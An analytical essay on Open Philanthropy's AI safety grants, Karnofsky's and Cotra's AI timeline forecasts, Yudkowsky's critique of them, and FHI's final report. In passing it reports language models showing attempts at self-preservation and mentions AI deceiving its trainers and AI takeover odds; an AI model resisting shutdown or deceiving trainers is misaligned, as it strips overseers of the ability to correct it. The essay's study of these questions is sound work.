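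Deep learning played a smaller part in this change. Karnofsky had guessed that people could usually see how an AI system reached its results, and that tools would be easier to build than agents. Deep learning made the first guess look wrong, and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it does, cast doubt on both. So the opacity of neural networks influenced both MIRI and Open Philanthropy, but MIRI looked for another foundation for AI, while Karnofsky became more willing to fund work on the risks, including work by people who built neural networks.

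He ended the discussion of AI by writing that the next time such a promising cause came along, "I hope to recognize it faster". He then asked how far he had been mistaken, counting his earlier views as a mistake only if he could easily have changed his mind sooner, or if he had held them for bad reasons such as stubbornness or not wanting to associate with low-status people. He knew of no good way to check, but he did not feel that he had been mistaken in this sense, because new observations had gradually changed his mind.

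A person's sense of their own motives is weak evidence. Karnofsky more usefully admitted that many people had educated themselves better than he had with a similar amount of time and effort, and had rationally disagreed with him. By his own account, then, a better judgment was possible before 2015. Unlike most retrospectives on this period, the document also predates GPT-2, GPT-3 and ChatGPT, so their success cannot have affected his memory of what he had thought about AI.

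### Where the money went

The table covers the grants that bear most directly on deep learning and on MIRI. It leaves out many others.

| Date | Recipient | Sum | Period | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | CHAI, Berkeley | $5,555,550 | 5 years | Establish AI safety as a research field |
| September 2016 (announced) | MIRI | $500,000 | 1 year | Possible value despite doubts about the research |
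| March 2017 | OpenAI | $30,000,000 | 3 years | A partnership and a board seat |
| July 2017 | Mila, Montreal | $2,400,000 | 4 years | Safety research at a leading deep learning group |
| July 2017 | Stanford (Percy Liang) | $1,337,600 | 4 years | Train researchers, make technical progress, build the field |
| October 2017 | MIRI | $3,750,000 | 3 years | A very favourable review of logical induction |
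| February 2019 | MIRI | $2,652,500 | 2 years | Much as before; a committee set the sum |
| April 2020 (announced) | MIRI | $7,703,750 | 2 years | Much as before; a committee set the sum |
| January 2021 | CHAI, Berkeley | $11,955,246 | 5 years | Expand research and student training |
| April 2022 | At least 24 researchers | $14,459,002 | Varied | Alignment projects using deep learning |

The OpenAI grant followed most directly from the 2016 forecast. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a broader partnership in which Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that OpenAI and DeepMind seemed to be the two organisations that best combined the aim of building transformative AI with leading research and first-rate staff. It added that if transformative AI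 came within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than groups that worked only on reducing risk.

Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was very large for the field. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, counted it as bigger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Open Philanthropy mainly wanted influence and a close view of the technology. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to encourage alignment research if there was promising work to do. The grant is therefore good evidence that Open Philanthropy took OpenAI's technology seriously, but weaker evidence of which safety research it wanted.

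Open Philanthropy also disclosed that Amodei and Christiano were OpenAI researchers and its own technical advisers, that they shared a house with Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Karnofsky had warned the year before that his closest advisers might be reinforcing his views too much. These relationships are a reason to look harder at the grant. They also allowed conversations that few other funders could have had, which helps to explain how a funder without much technical expertise of its own formed a better view of deep learning than many specialists had.

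The university grants funded work close to neural networks in 2017, but they were much smaller, at about $600,000 a year for Montreal and $330,000 a year for Stanford. Open Philanthropy (2017) gave two-thirds of the Montreal money to Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues, whose group it regarded as one of the best in the world at deep learning, and the rest to Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup at McGill University. The Stanford grant supported Percy Liang and three graduate students, and Open Philanthropy described it as one of several planned grants to top AI researchers.

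### The growing grants to MIRI

MIRI's funding is harder to reconcile with the forecast. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had its advisers and eight outside academics examine recent results from MIRI. With one clear exception, they found the work difficult but not impressive. Open Philanthropy's advisers compared the total to what a bright graduate student might produce alone in one to three years. MIRI had warned beforehand that, without much longer discussions, reviewers would probably react this way whether or not the work was good.

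The advisers also largely agreed that agent foundations would help least if deep learning produced transformative AI by about 2036. Open Philanthropy chose to give MIRI a single grant of $500,000 over $1.5 million a year for two years. It acknowledged that its assessment might be wrong, credited MIRI with raising the alignment problem when hardly anyone else did, and hoped that the new machine-learning agenda would be better. MIRI (2016) announced that the money would support both agendas. Open Philanthropy expected to stop its support after two or three years unless it saw a stronger case for the research.

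Open Philanthropy instead increased its support. By the time of the October 2017 grant, MIRI had cut back the machine-learning agenda. Open Philanthropy now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget, although its advisers were on balance still sceptical of the research. The review of logical induction had persuaded it that MIRI's work had a real chance of being extremely valuable, partly because the work was so unlike other safety research. It also worried less about seeming to endorse MIRI too strongly, because it had by then funded several other groups.

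Open Philanthropy published brief reasons for its next two grants. In 2019 it wrote that it saw the advantages and drawbacks much as before, and that it had set the amount by combining the judgments of its "committee for effective altruism support". It gave nearly the same explanation for the 2020 grant, which was almost three times as large. The 2020 grant and money left from 2019 together came to $4.38 million a year, roughly 60% of the budget that MIRI (2020) expected for 2020 and 2021.

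At that time MIRI was still looking for an alternative to gradient descent and keeping most of its results private. OpenAI published GPT-3 a month after MIRI announced the grant, and by the end of the year Soares had written that MIRI's search had largely failed. In 2020 Open Philanthropy was giving MIRI about twice as much a year as the original Berkeley, Montreal and Stanford grants provided together.

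Open Philanthropy could defend this with its policy of supporting work for many possible futures. A 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 left a large chance that it would arrive later or by another route, and MIRI's theory might have mattered more in those cases. However, in explaining the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy had argued that its work on AI risk would matter disproportionately if transformative AI came early. Its advisers expected agent foundations to help least if transformative AI came early through deep learning.

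The policy therefore justifies giving MIRI something, but it does not explain why the sum rose so much. The favourable review and Open Philanthropy's respect for MIRI's independence of mind explain part of the rise. The committee may have had other good reasons that do not appear in the short public explanations.

### A fund for deep learning research

In 2021 Open Philanthropy asked researchers to propose alignment projects that used deep learning systems. It announced the awards in *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*, and they totalled $14,459,002 in April 2022. The 24 recipients it named included David Bau at Northeastern University, Samuel Bowman at New York University and Chelsea Finn at Stanford. Seven were working on better ways to use human feedback, seven on making AI truthful and honest, and two on measuring and forecasting risks.

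This is the only grant in the table that made deep learning a condition of the research. The awards came almost six years after Karnofsky's forecast and seven months before ChatGPT, so ChatGPT's success cannot have prompted them. They totalled slightly less than the four MIRI grants, which added up to $14.6 million but were spread over about six years.

Open Philanthropy turned to deep learning in 2017 if the turn is dated by the largest sum in the table, which went to OpenAI. If it is dated by the research programme on neural networks that Open Philanthropy designed and advertised itself, the turn came in 2021 and 2022. Both dates are later than the judgment in Karnofsky's 2016 post.

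### What its leaders said in 2025

In March 2025, Alexander Berger, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now leads it, quoted Karnofsky's forecast in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* and described both the forecast and the early investments in building the field as "very prescient in hindsight" (Berger, 2025). In their essay from the same year, Berger and Oehlsen wrote that some of Open Philanthropy's early views had felt radical and now looked accurate or even conservative.

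The forecast deserves much of this praise. Karnofsky published it when few philanthropists took the subject seriously, and he was right that deep learning had a long way to go. But calling the forecast "conservative" implies that its 10% estimate may have been too low. Berger and Oehlsen pointed out that users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the median date for AGI at June 2033, which implies a better than even chance before 2036. Metaculus's AGI differs from transformative AI, so the two forecasts are not exactly comparable. Still, if 10% was too low, Open Philanthropy had more reason to spend quickly than it realised.

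Berger and Oehlsen defended the cautious start by saying there were few obvious ways to improve the outcome when the field was so new. In 2016 Karnofsky had made a similar point about the lack of ready grants, so they did not invent this explanation afterwards. But it fits policy better than technical research. As an example of the uncertainty, they quoted a 2020 post in which their colleague Luke Muehlhauser asked whether tighter regulation, or faster AI development in general, would make a catastrophe more or less likely. Neither question gives a reason to delay experiments on neural networks. The field lacked people ready to run such experiments, but *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had already listed some in June 2016, and Karnofsky added a link to it to his own post that month.

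In their essay, Berger and Oehlsen also defended funding groups that disagreed about the risks and how to reduce them, and regarded this disagreement as a strength of the early grants. Their description fits Open Philanthropy, which funded both OpenAI and MIRI, and it agrees with what Karnofsky wrote in 2016. They did not say how much each side should have received.

Of the two writers, Berger was there from the start but described himself as fairly new to running the whole organisation, while Emily Oehlsen joined in April 2021 and took charge of its AI work only in March 2025. Karnofsky, who had made the original case, left in April 2024, according to an editor's note on *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)* (Karnofsky 2016).

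### Regrets about pace and regrets about direction

Open Philanthropy committed roughly $50 million to technical safety research in 2024, about half of it for better tests of what AI agents can do. In his clearest admission, Berger wrote that this rate of spending was "too slow", that support should have grown faster and earlier, and that "we're now playing catchup". He blamed the difficulty of hiring qualified senior people and disappointment with the results of past technical grants.

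Other staff had described the shortage of people. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the 2020 "biological anchors" forecast of transformative AI, began making technical grants in November 2022 and was for a time the only person at Open Philanthropy whose main job was to fund such research. Daniel Dewey, an earlier programme officer for AI risk, had left by May 2021. Somebody must have handled technical grants in between, since the deep learning awards date from April 2022, but Open Philanthropy clearly had few people working on them for a funder that had called AI an outstanding cause in 2016.

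Peter Favaloro, who took over the technical grants in late 2024, gave a similar account in an online discussion. He agreed with a critic that a shortage of grantmakers, due partly to difficulty in hiring, had held back technical funding over the previous year or two. He added that when the team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding. The two problems are compatible, because a funder with more staff can publish requests, help researchers shape proposals and create some of the projects it wants to support, as the 2021 request had done.

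Hiring is a constraint, and Berger reported that a search for a senior outsider with long experience of technical safety had failed. But Open Philanthropy grew from just over 100 people to nearly 150 during 2024, and Karnofsky had identified staff time as the main shortage eight years earlier. So the lack of technical grantmakers was partly a result of how the organisation set its priorities, and its leaders had ample warning of it.

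None of this expresses regret about the kind of research Open Philanthropy funded. An organisation could have funded the right work on neural networks and still have spent too little on it. Only regret about the kind of research would be relevant to whether Open Philanthropy turned to deep learning too late.

Berger came closest to one when he admitted that Open Philanthropy had been slow to recognise how much progress in AI was changing what technical research could achieve. Capable language models had begun to show some of the behaviour that safety researchers had long predicted, such as attempts at self-preservation, and researchers could now test their ideas on real systems. He was explaining why research on neural networks had become more valuable, but Open Philanthropy was already funding such research by then, so his regret is still mostly about the scale of that funding.

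Berger did not say which past grants had disappointed. If he meant the theoretical work at MIRI, the lesson would be that Open Philanthropy should have moved its money to neural networks sooner. He may instead have meant the academic research on neural networks it funded from 2017 onwards. In that case, the systems of the time may have been too weak for the research to achieve much, and an earlier turn would have led to more disappointment. Internal reviews of those grants would help settle this.

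In his explanation, Berger also did not say whether anyone at Open Philanthropy had held back because they expected transformative AI to take decades, a question that was publicly disputed in December 2025.

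## Did long forecasts control Open Philanthropy's funding before ChatGPT?

MIRI's co-founder, Yudkowsky (2025), wrote in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that Open Philanthropy had held bad beliefs about when advanced AI would arrive and how likely it was to end in ruin. He thought these beliefs had controlled its money and publicity at the expense of saner ones. He made the same charge against effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and especially its Oxford branch. He had been saying this in private and felt guilty that nobody had been able to answer, so he asked insiders for evidence that he was wrong.

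Yudkowsky gave two examples. Cotra's 2020 biological anchors model put the median date for transformative AI around 2050. A 2021 report by Joe Carlsmith, an Open Philanthropy researcher, estimated a roughly 5% chance of catastrophe from AI that seeks power. Yudkowsky thought Carlsmith had broken the disaster into many steps, given each too low a probability, and multiplied them to get a small number. He recalled staff telling him in person that the two reports represented Open Philanthropy's view and that MIRI should expect funding decisions to rest on roughly those premises.

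He would accept either of two kinds of evidence against the charge. One was that people whose median forecast for AGI was less than 30 years away, or who put the chance of ruin above 10%, had real power over substantial sums. The other was that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind their views. It would not be enough that staff argued freely, wrote forum posts, or invited dissenters to talks and parties, or that there was a public concession that AGI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. He compared such a concession to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking steamship announcing, while others shout for the lifeboats, that there is a 10% chance of the ship going down as early as next week.

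Yudkowsky considered only opinions from before ChatGPT. He said that ChatGPT had changed which opinions drew contemptuous looks, so Open Philanthropy's later beliefs revealed little about how it had formed its earlier ones.

The distinction between tolerating a view and acting on it is reasonable, but the test does not clearly separate what staff believed from what they funded, and much of the later disagreement was about how the two differed.

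### How biological anchors works

Cotra's model estimates when somebody will be able to afford enough computation to train transformative AI. She defined the term more strictly than Karnofsky had, as software that would speed up world economic growth about tenfold, to 20% or 30% a year, if people used it everywhere it was profitable.

The three main parts of the model are Cotra's estimates of how much computation the training would take with 2020 methods, how quickly better methods would reduce that amount, and how much computation the biggest spender could buy in each later year. The probability that transformative AI is affordable by a given year is the probability that the biggest spender could by then buy as much computation as the training would require.

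The first part is the hardest because nobody has trained such a system. Cotra used six comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. An operation here is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median operations needed in 2020 | Requirement halves every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one human brain computes while growing up | 10^28 | 3.5 years |
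| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets useful feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 3 years |
| Genome | A network with about as many weights as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 3 years |
| Medium horizon | The same brain-sized network, with feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 2 years |
| Long horizon | The same network, with feedback after months or years | 10^38 | 2 years |
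| Evolution | What all animal brains computed, from the first neurons to modern humans | 10^41 | 2 years |

The highest median among the anchors is ten trillion times the lowest. Cotra gave each anchor a weight and combined them into a single probability distribution, so the result depends heavily on her judgment about which anchors to trust.

To estimate how much computation would be affordable, she assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that this spending would double every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's output. She also assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years. Over ten years, spending rises 32-fold and the price falls 16-fold, which buys 512 times as much computation. On the medium-horizon anchor, the computation required also falls 32-fold over the same period, so together these changes close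 a gap of about 16,000-fold.

At that rate, reducing the starting requirement tenfold brings the date forward by about two and a half years. The effect is larger for later dates, because Cotra expected all three trends to flatten eventually. Someone who mostly trusts the lifetime and short-horizon anchors will therefore get a much earlier date than someone who mostly trusts the long-horizon and evolution anchors, even if they agree about everything else.

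Some of the inputs could be checked in 2020. OpenAI researchers had found that the computation needed to match AlexNet fell about 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. Cotra cited this result but assumed slower progress. Christiano had told her that an earlier survey of six areas of computing suggested halving times between 13 and 36 months, which makes her choice cautious but defensible. Using 16 months instead of two years would move the medium-horizon date by about two years per decade, much less than a different choice of anchor could.

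The model also assumes that training neural networks at a much larger scale can produce transformative AI. Its median of 2050 was therefore a forecast about cost, and was compatible with believing that deep learning would work. If this forecast slowed Open Philanthropy, its mistake was different from Yudkowsky's, which was to expect too little from neural networks.

### Objections and revisions

In December 2021, Yudkowsky had attacked the method used in Cotra's report in an essay called *Biology-Inspired AI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He mainly argued that brains, evolution and computer programs use computation so differently that we can infer very little about how much one will need from how much another uses. Similarly, nobody would predict when AGI will arrive by asking when computers could draw about 20 watts, the power a human brain uses.

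This objection is strongest against the genome anchor and the evolution anchor, which counts the experience of every animal that ever lived. It is weaker against the three horizon anchors, which take the size of the network from the brain but estimate how much training it needs partly from how real networks behaved as they grew. Yudkowsky was also reluctant to offer his own date. He later summarised his reply to Cotra as saying that neither of them knew, that her premises were clearly false, and that if she insisted on hearing which way she was wrong, her timelines were too long.

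Karnofsky (2021) defended Cotra's method as very useful in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, though he agreed that it had most of the specific weaknesses people had pointed out to him. He made a similar case to the economist Tyler Cowen, who published it on Marginal Revolution as *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022). Karnofsky compared the dispute to one between climate scientists, who may argue over details that nobody can estimate well while agreeing on a broad picture that outsiders should take seriously.

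In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT, Cotra moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040 and put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 35%. One of her reasons was that AI able to automate AI research might be enough to bring about transformative AI. Carlsmith had raised his estimate from 5% to more than 10% in May of that year. Both of Yudkowsky's examples had therefore moved in the direction he wanted, and past his thresholds, before his cutoff. A commenter asked whether an organisation that needed only two years to make such a change could be hopeless. However, Cotra's revision was a personal forum post, which Yudkowsky had said would not count, and neither revision shows who controlled the grants.

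Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who later led the scenario *AI 2027*, used Cotra's model to argue for much shorter timelines. He had once called her report the best thing anyone had written on the subject. He thought her framework was sound but her estimate of the computation needed with 2020 methods was far too high. He recalled going through her spreadsheet, changing each parameter to what he thought was right, and getting a median of about 2030.

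Yudkowsky took this as further evidence against the method. He argued that if the same model could produce 2030 or 2050, its users were starting from an intuition and then choosing parameters to match. Kokotajlo replied that, as far as he could tell, playing with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already believe. Another participant denied that Kokotajlo's later work was built on Cotra's.

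Both men have a point. A model whose forecasts vary by 20 years across assumptions that serious people hold cannot settle when AI will arrive, and nobody should have treated 2050 as a finding. But Kokotajlo did learn from it exactly where he disagreed with Cotra. That gives some support to his side of the argument about Open Philanthropy, since anyone there who doubted the inputs could have done the same.

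It is also too early to say how wrong the original forecast was. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, the researcher Matthew Barnett pointed out how extreme Cotra's definition was. He still thought a median of about 2050 was reasonable for growth of 20% to 30% a year, and gave 2045 as his own. Another commenter compared her record with that of Yudkowsky, who in 2017 had bet the economist Bryan Caplan at even odds that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030. Yudkowsky answered that it is better to admit ignorance than to publish "a bunch of wrong stuff". The commenter disagreed that he had only admitted ignorance, citing the bet and a remark in December 2022 that children conceived then might have a fair chance of living to see kindergarten.

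### What the grantmakers say they were doing

A commenter familiar with the staff's thinking gave the most direct answer about money, saying that the possibility of timelines under 30 years, or of a risk above 10%, strongly affected Open Philanthropy's decisions. According to the commenter, many staff held such views themselves. Many also thought that money could do more good if AI came soon and was hard to align, so they concentrated on those cases. The commenter had the impression that most AI safety funding was aimed at those cases, but was unsure how to measure this. The commenter also thought Carlsmith's low estimate was silly when it appeared, and believed that most of the people making these grants had put the risk higher.

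A funder whose median forecast for AI is 2050 can still spend mostly on preparing for the chance that it arrives by 2036. Suppose that chance is 10%, and a dollar does ten times as much good if AI arrives by then as it does if AI arrives later. The early case then accounts for slightly more than half of the expected benefit. The ten-to-one ratio is only an illustration, but Open Philanthropy publicly made this kind of argument when it explained its 2017 grant to OpenAI.

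Yudkowsky thought money given in this spirit did harm. He described grantmakers telling researchers that AI was probably many years away and probably wouldn't kill everyone, but that they would pay for some papers just in case, and researchers then writing papers that made things worse. The commenter called this a poor model of the staff's attitudes. Another commenter objected to the steamship comparison, saying that the passenger in the expensive suit was also one of the main people preparing for the ship to sink sooner.

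Neither side examined individual grants, though that was the obvious next step. The OpenAI grant is the best evidence against the strongest form of the charge, because long before ChatGPT, Open Philanthropy justified it partly by the chance that advanced AI would arrive early. The grant does not quite meet Yudkowsky's test, because he had said that conceding a 10% chance by 2036 would not count. But he was ruling out public statements, and a concession that helped justify a $30 million grant is considerably stronger evidence than a statement.

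The alignment awards of April 2022, which required work on deep learning, fit the staff's account too. Research on present systems is most useful if advanced AI resembles them, and that resemblance is more likely if advanced AI comes soon. However, someone who expected transformative AI in 2050 could also have made these awards to train researchers, so we cannot determine from the records alone which view motivated them.

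MIRI's grants from Open Philanthropy grew, but this does not show that long forecasts did MIRI no harm. Open Philanthropy announced the last grant in April 2020, before Cotra circulated her draft that September and Carlsmith's report came out the following year. If staff told Yudkowsky that both reports would govern MIRI's chances, they must have been talking about later applications, and the earlier grants cannot show whether that was true.

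### Karnofsky's own views

Karnofsky probably wrote one of the replies. Its author identified a post as probably the best public description of his state of mind about timelines in November 2021, and broadly for several years before that. Karnofsky published his defence of biological anchors on 18 November 2021, so the date and subject both match, but this does not prove that he wrote the reply.

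Yudkowsky recalled that when Open Philanthropy's leaders disagreed with Cotra about timelines, they usually expected AI later than she did. The public record of Karnofsky, the most important of those leaders, mostly supports this. His 2021 essay series, *The Most Important Century*, put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060, and about two-thirds by 2100. His median was therefore almost 40 years away, and later than Cotra's.

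Karnofsky's record on risk is less clear. Late in 2022 he wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover under 10% or over 90%. A commenter who quoted this conceded that it came too late for Yudkowsky's test, but guessed that Karnofsky had believed it for some time. Karnofsky, who apparently wrote the reply, agreed with a related description of his earlier view and added that his upper limit would now be lower, perhaps around 50%. If he did write it, the person with the most influence over the grants probably thought that AI was more than 30 years away, as alleged, but put the risk at 10% or more, contrary to the charge.

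Other senior staff were more worried. The head of Open Philanthropy's AI governance team wrote, in a separate discussion, that superintelligence built under anything close to present conditions would probably kill or disempower everyone. The writer had personally read the arguments this way since 2010, but was more agnostic overall after giving weight to other people's opinions. This is fairly good evidence that someone who thought the risk was high had authority over grants, which is what Yudkowsky asked for. However, it is a recollection, and the writer did not connect the belief to any particular decision.

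### Advisers who kept quiet

Several people recalled that those advising Open Philanthropy expected AI sooner than Cotra did. The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, replied to Yudkowsky that a couple of leading safety researchers had begun arguing for five-year timelines in 2017. He said many others, including close advisers to people at Open Philanthropy, expected AI in 10 to 20 years. His impression was that people around the organisation generally had shorter timelines than Cotra's report. Toby Ord, also an Oxford philosopher, produced forecasts from 2017 that also contradict the charge as it applies to Oxford.

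A commenter on LessWrong, the online forum where much of the dispute took place, recalled a talk at a private event in 2018 by roughly two people whom Open Philanthropy worked with closely or treated as senior advisers on AI. The speakers wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality, because speaking openly might lead other people to conclude that AI was important to get involved in without also concluding that it was dangerous. The commenter thought this secrecy was a significant part of how Open Philanthropy formed and signalled its beliefs.

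We can't check this story, because the commenter felt obliged not to name the speakers or give details. If true, it would help Open Philanthropy on one half of the test, since people with short timelines had access to the grantmakers, although access is different from making the decisions. It would hurt on the other half, because the public heard mainly the longer forecasts while the advisers deliberately kept the shorter ones private, even if they did so for fear of speeding up AI. Yudkowsky had complained about this imbalance.

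Cotra first shared the biological anchors report as a draft, wrote that it did not represent Open Philanthropy's position, and asked people not to spread it widely in simplified form. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher formerly at FHI, saw both reports as "earnest attempts" to work things out in public. He disagreed with parts of them and admitted that their coming from a major funder confused matters, but he was glad that anyone was arguing in such detail. Yudkowsky accepted that the attempts were earnest and replied that people can be earnest and still look bad.

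The disclaimer meant less after Karnofsky had defended the model in his essays and in correspondence with a well-known economist. Yudkowsky therefore has the stronger argument about publicity in 2021, but he doesn't consider the audience. Karnofsky was trying to persuade people who thought transformative AI was centuries away or pure fantasy, and for them a median of 2050 or 2060 was alarmingly soon. One commenter recalled that Cotra's report had moved many effective altruists in the right direction because it treated dates after 2100 as unlikely.

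### When Davidson finished his takeoff model

Open Philanthropy published a more urgent forecast in January 2023. Tom Davidson, another of its researchers, had modelled how quickly AI would go from being able to do a fifth of the world's mental work to all of it, allowing for AI that speeds up its own development. Because the report came out about two months after ChatGPT's release, some readers might suspect that Open Philanthropy had held it back until short timelines were more widely accepted.

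The evidence suggests that Davidson's report was not a reaction to ChatGPT. A commenter who had done much of the engineering for the model wrote that Davidson had the basic argument in a spreadsheet by December 2021, spent the following year adding features, collecting criticism and testing the results, and had an essentially final report well before ChatGPT. Another commenter pointed out that Open Philanthropy's large research reports usually took more than a year and ended with a slow round of expert review. This commenter doubted that a badly broken organisation could have noticed the change in public mood, altered its strategy, and revised and released a long technical report within two months.

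This part of the dispute seems close to settled. The first commenter worked on the project and gave dates that the spreadsheet's edit history could confirm. These dates show that before ChatGPT, Open Philanthropy was already paying for research that pointed toward shorter timelines, but not that the research had affected any grants by then. The public could not read the research until after the cutoff.

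### The contest for critics

Yudkowsky's other evidence was a contest in which Open Philanthropy paid people to challenge its views. Schukraft (2022) announced it in *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* on 21 November 2022, nine days before ChatGPT. When the contest opened, Schukraft and Favaloro (2023), in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, asked for essays on either the probability of AGI by 2043 or the probability that humanity would lose control of it with catastrophic results. The judges, all Open Philanthropy employees, put the probability of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%, and the probability of catastrophic loss of control, assuming AGI by 2070, between about 5% and 50%.

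Open Philanthropy received 135 entries to its 2023 AI Worldviews Contest and divided $225,000 among six of them (Schukraft, 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). One winning essay argued that financial markets did not expect AGI within 30 years. Another put the chance that AI would deceive its trainers by default below 1%, and a third argued that AI trained to imitate people would probably not threaten human survival. The other three also gave reasons to worry less about AI risk. Open Philanthropy awarded a further $75,000 to a forecasting tournament that it considered the best recent challenge to its views.

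Yudkowsky said he could have predicted this. In his view, Open Philanthropy wanted to seem open to daring criticism but could reward it only when it pointed toward longer timelines and lower risk. Schukraft had already answered a similar question in 2023. He wrote that the judges were looking for the best challenges to their beliefs, so it was not surprising that the winners were more sceptical of the risk than the judges were. He added that the judges did not endorse every argument, that the winning essays had not changed their views very much, and that other employees might have picked different winners.

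His explanation is incomplete. None of the judges thought AGI by 2043 was more likely than not, so an essay arguing for 80% would have challenged them just as much as one arguing for 2%. One such challenge, recommended by a reader who commented on the results, was Marius Hobbhahn's essay on why his disagreements with biological anchors led him to shorter timelines, but it did not win. Other readers were surprised by the winners, including the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who had already published a rebuttal of the essay on financial markets and could not see why the judges rated it so highly.

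Yudkowsky's use of the contest also conflicts with his insistence that only opinions from before ChatGPT were relevant, because the judges read the entries and chose the winners in 2023. At most, the results suggest a way of thinking that may have predated ChatGPT. The sums were also tiny by Open Philanthropy's standards, and the panel included staff from its global health programme, so the contest is poor evidence about what controlled its AI grants. The judges' probabilities are more useful, because Open Philanthropy published them at the time instead of reconstructing them later. They show that fairly long timelines were still common among the staff it trusted to judge the question, even after ChatGPT.

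### What would decide the rest

Yudkowsky's charge seems about half right. Open Philanthropy's best-known forecasts put the median around 30 years away or later until 2022, and Karnofsky promoted them. Yudkowsky's claim that these forecasts controlled the funding is much weaker, given the public reasons for the OpenAI grant and several people's recollections of the grantmakers. Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, accepted in another exchange that many past and present staff had very reasonable views. In the same exchange, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said he had come to think better of the people just below the leadership, but that their beliefs mattered "surprisingly little" for what became a priority. If Habryka is right, showing that many employees were worried would not rebut Yudkowsky's charge.

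Most of the replies also concern which projects Open Philanthropy chose, but a long median forecast would probably have had more effect on how much it spent. A funder that expects to have 30 years can reasonably save its money and wait for better opportunities. That might help explain the slow growth in technical spending that Berger regretted, though he gave other reasons and nobody in the dispute produced a budget.

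Open Philanthropy's spending plans from 2017 to 2022 would be the most useful documents, if they state which AI timelines the planners assumed. The internal case for each large AI grant might show whether its author was thinking of 2035 or 2055, and whether anyone with a shorter forecast lost an argument over it. Records of any discussion about renewing MIRI's funding after 2020 would help check what Yudkowsky remembers staff telling him. Dated forecasts by the people who approved the grants would show whether people with short timelines lacked power, as he thinks.

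## What do other safety groups say about their own timing?

Soares admitted that MIRI's search for an alternative to gradient descent had largely failed, and Berger that Open Philanthropy had increased its spending too slowly. No other major safety group seems to have published anything as direct about its own record. FHI and 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, have written about their failures without mentioning a late turn to deep learning. Anthropic and OpenAI have written about deep learning, mostly to explain what their founders noticed early or how their expectations later changed.

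### FHI's final report

FHI published its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), in April 2024, the month it closed. Anders Sandberg, who had worked there for most of its existence, called the report an epitaph and a kind of oral history. He had comments from former colleagues, but he warned that the perspective was his own and that the report was neither unbiased nor complete. Although it carries the institute's name, we would treat it as one senior researcher's recollection.

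Sandberg does claim foresight, though about AI in general. He writes that in FHI's early days most mainstream thinkers expected slow progress, and FHI was unusual in thinking AI might transform the world fairly soon. He thinks the surprising advances in machine learning in the 2010s vindicated this view "to some extent", and those of the 2020s perhaps even more.

A paper Bostrom wrote in 1997, before he founded FHI, partly supports him. In it, he estimated that enough computing power for human-level AI would become available between 2004 and 2024. Like Cotra's biological anchors, the estimate relied on a comparison with the brain. The paper shows that Bostrom took the possibility of early AI seriously, but a hardware forecast is weak evidence that he expected AI to be built with neural networks.

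FHI began its move into AI safety before AlexNet, so deep learning cannot have been the reason. Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, and the chapter on AI grew until it became *Superintelligence*. In January 2011, about 20 months before AlexNet, FHI held its first conference devoted to AI, where Demis Hassabis gave a talk on behalf of the newly founded DeepMind. FHI hired Stuart Armstrong as a technical safety researcher that year and Daniel Dewey, who later wrote the 2017 criticism of MIRI, the next.

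Sandberg also says little about neural networks when describing the technical research that followed. FHI's researchers studied how to keep an AI isolated, make it indifferent to certain facts, let people correct or interrupt it, and infer human values from behaviour. By 2017 some were working on ways for people to intervene during reinforcement learning. Much of this could apply to neural networks, but FHI as a whole never made them its main subject. It responded to deep learning mainly by studying policy, through an AI governance team that became its largest. Sandberg links that team's growth to deep learning, writing that governance questions became more pressing as the deep learning revolution made the course of AI clearer.

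Sandberg lists among FHI's failures that it put too little effort into university politics, misjudged how other parts of Oxford would take its messages, and grew without developing enough internal structure. He doesn't name any research topic that it took up too late. He defends its general method, which was to find neglected subjects before they became fashionable, show that progress was possible and pass them on to others. Someone who judges an institute by how many subjects it started early is unlikely to ask whether it was slow to notice a change within one of them.

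It would be fair to ask that question about whole brain emulation, the idea of copying a brain's structure into software. FHI held a workshop on it in 2007 and published a technical roadmap, written by Sandberg and Bostrom, in 2008. At the time the institute had only three salaried researchers besides its director. Sandberg defends the project by pointing to later progress in the field, and writes that many of the hopes of 2007 are now practical reality. He does not compare the project with work on neural networks. It would be harsh to blame FHI for a choice it made five years before AlexNet, but a fuller retrospective might have discussed when the case for working on neural networks instead grew stronger.

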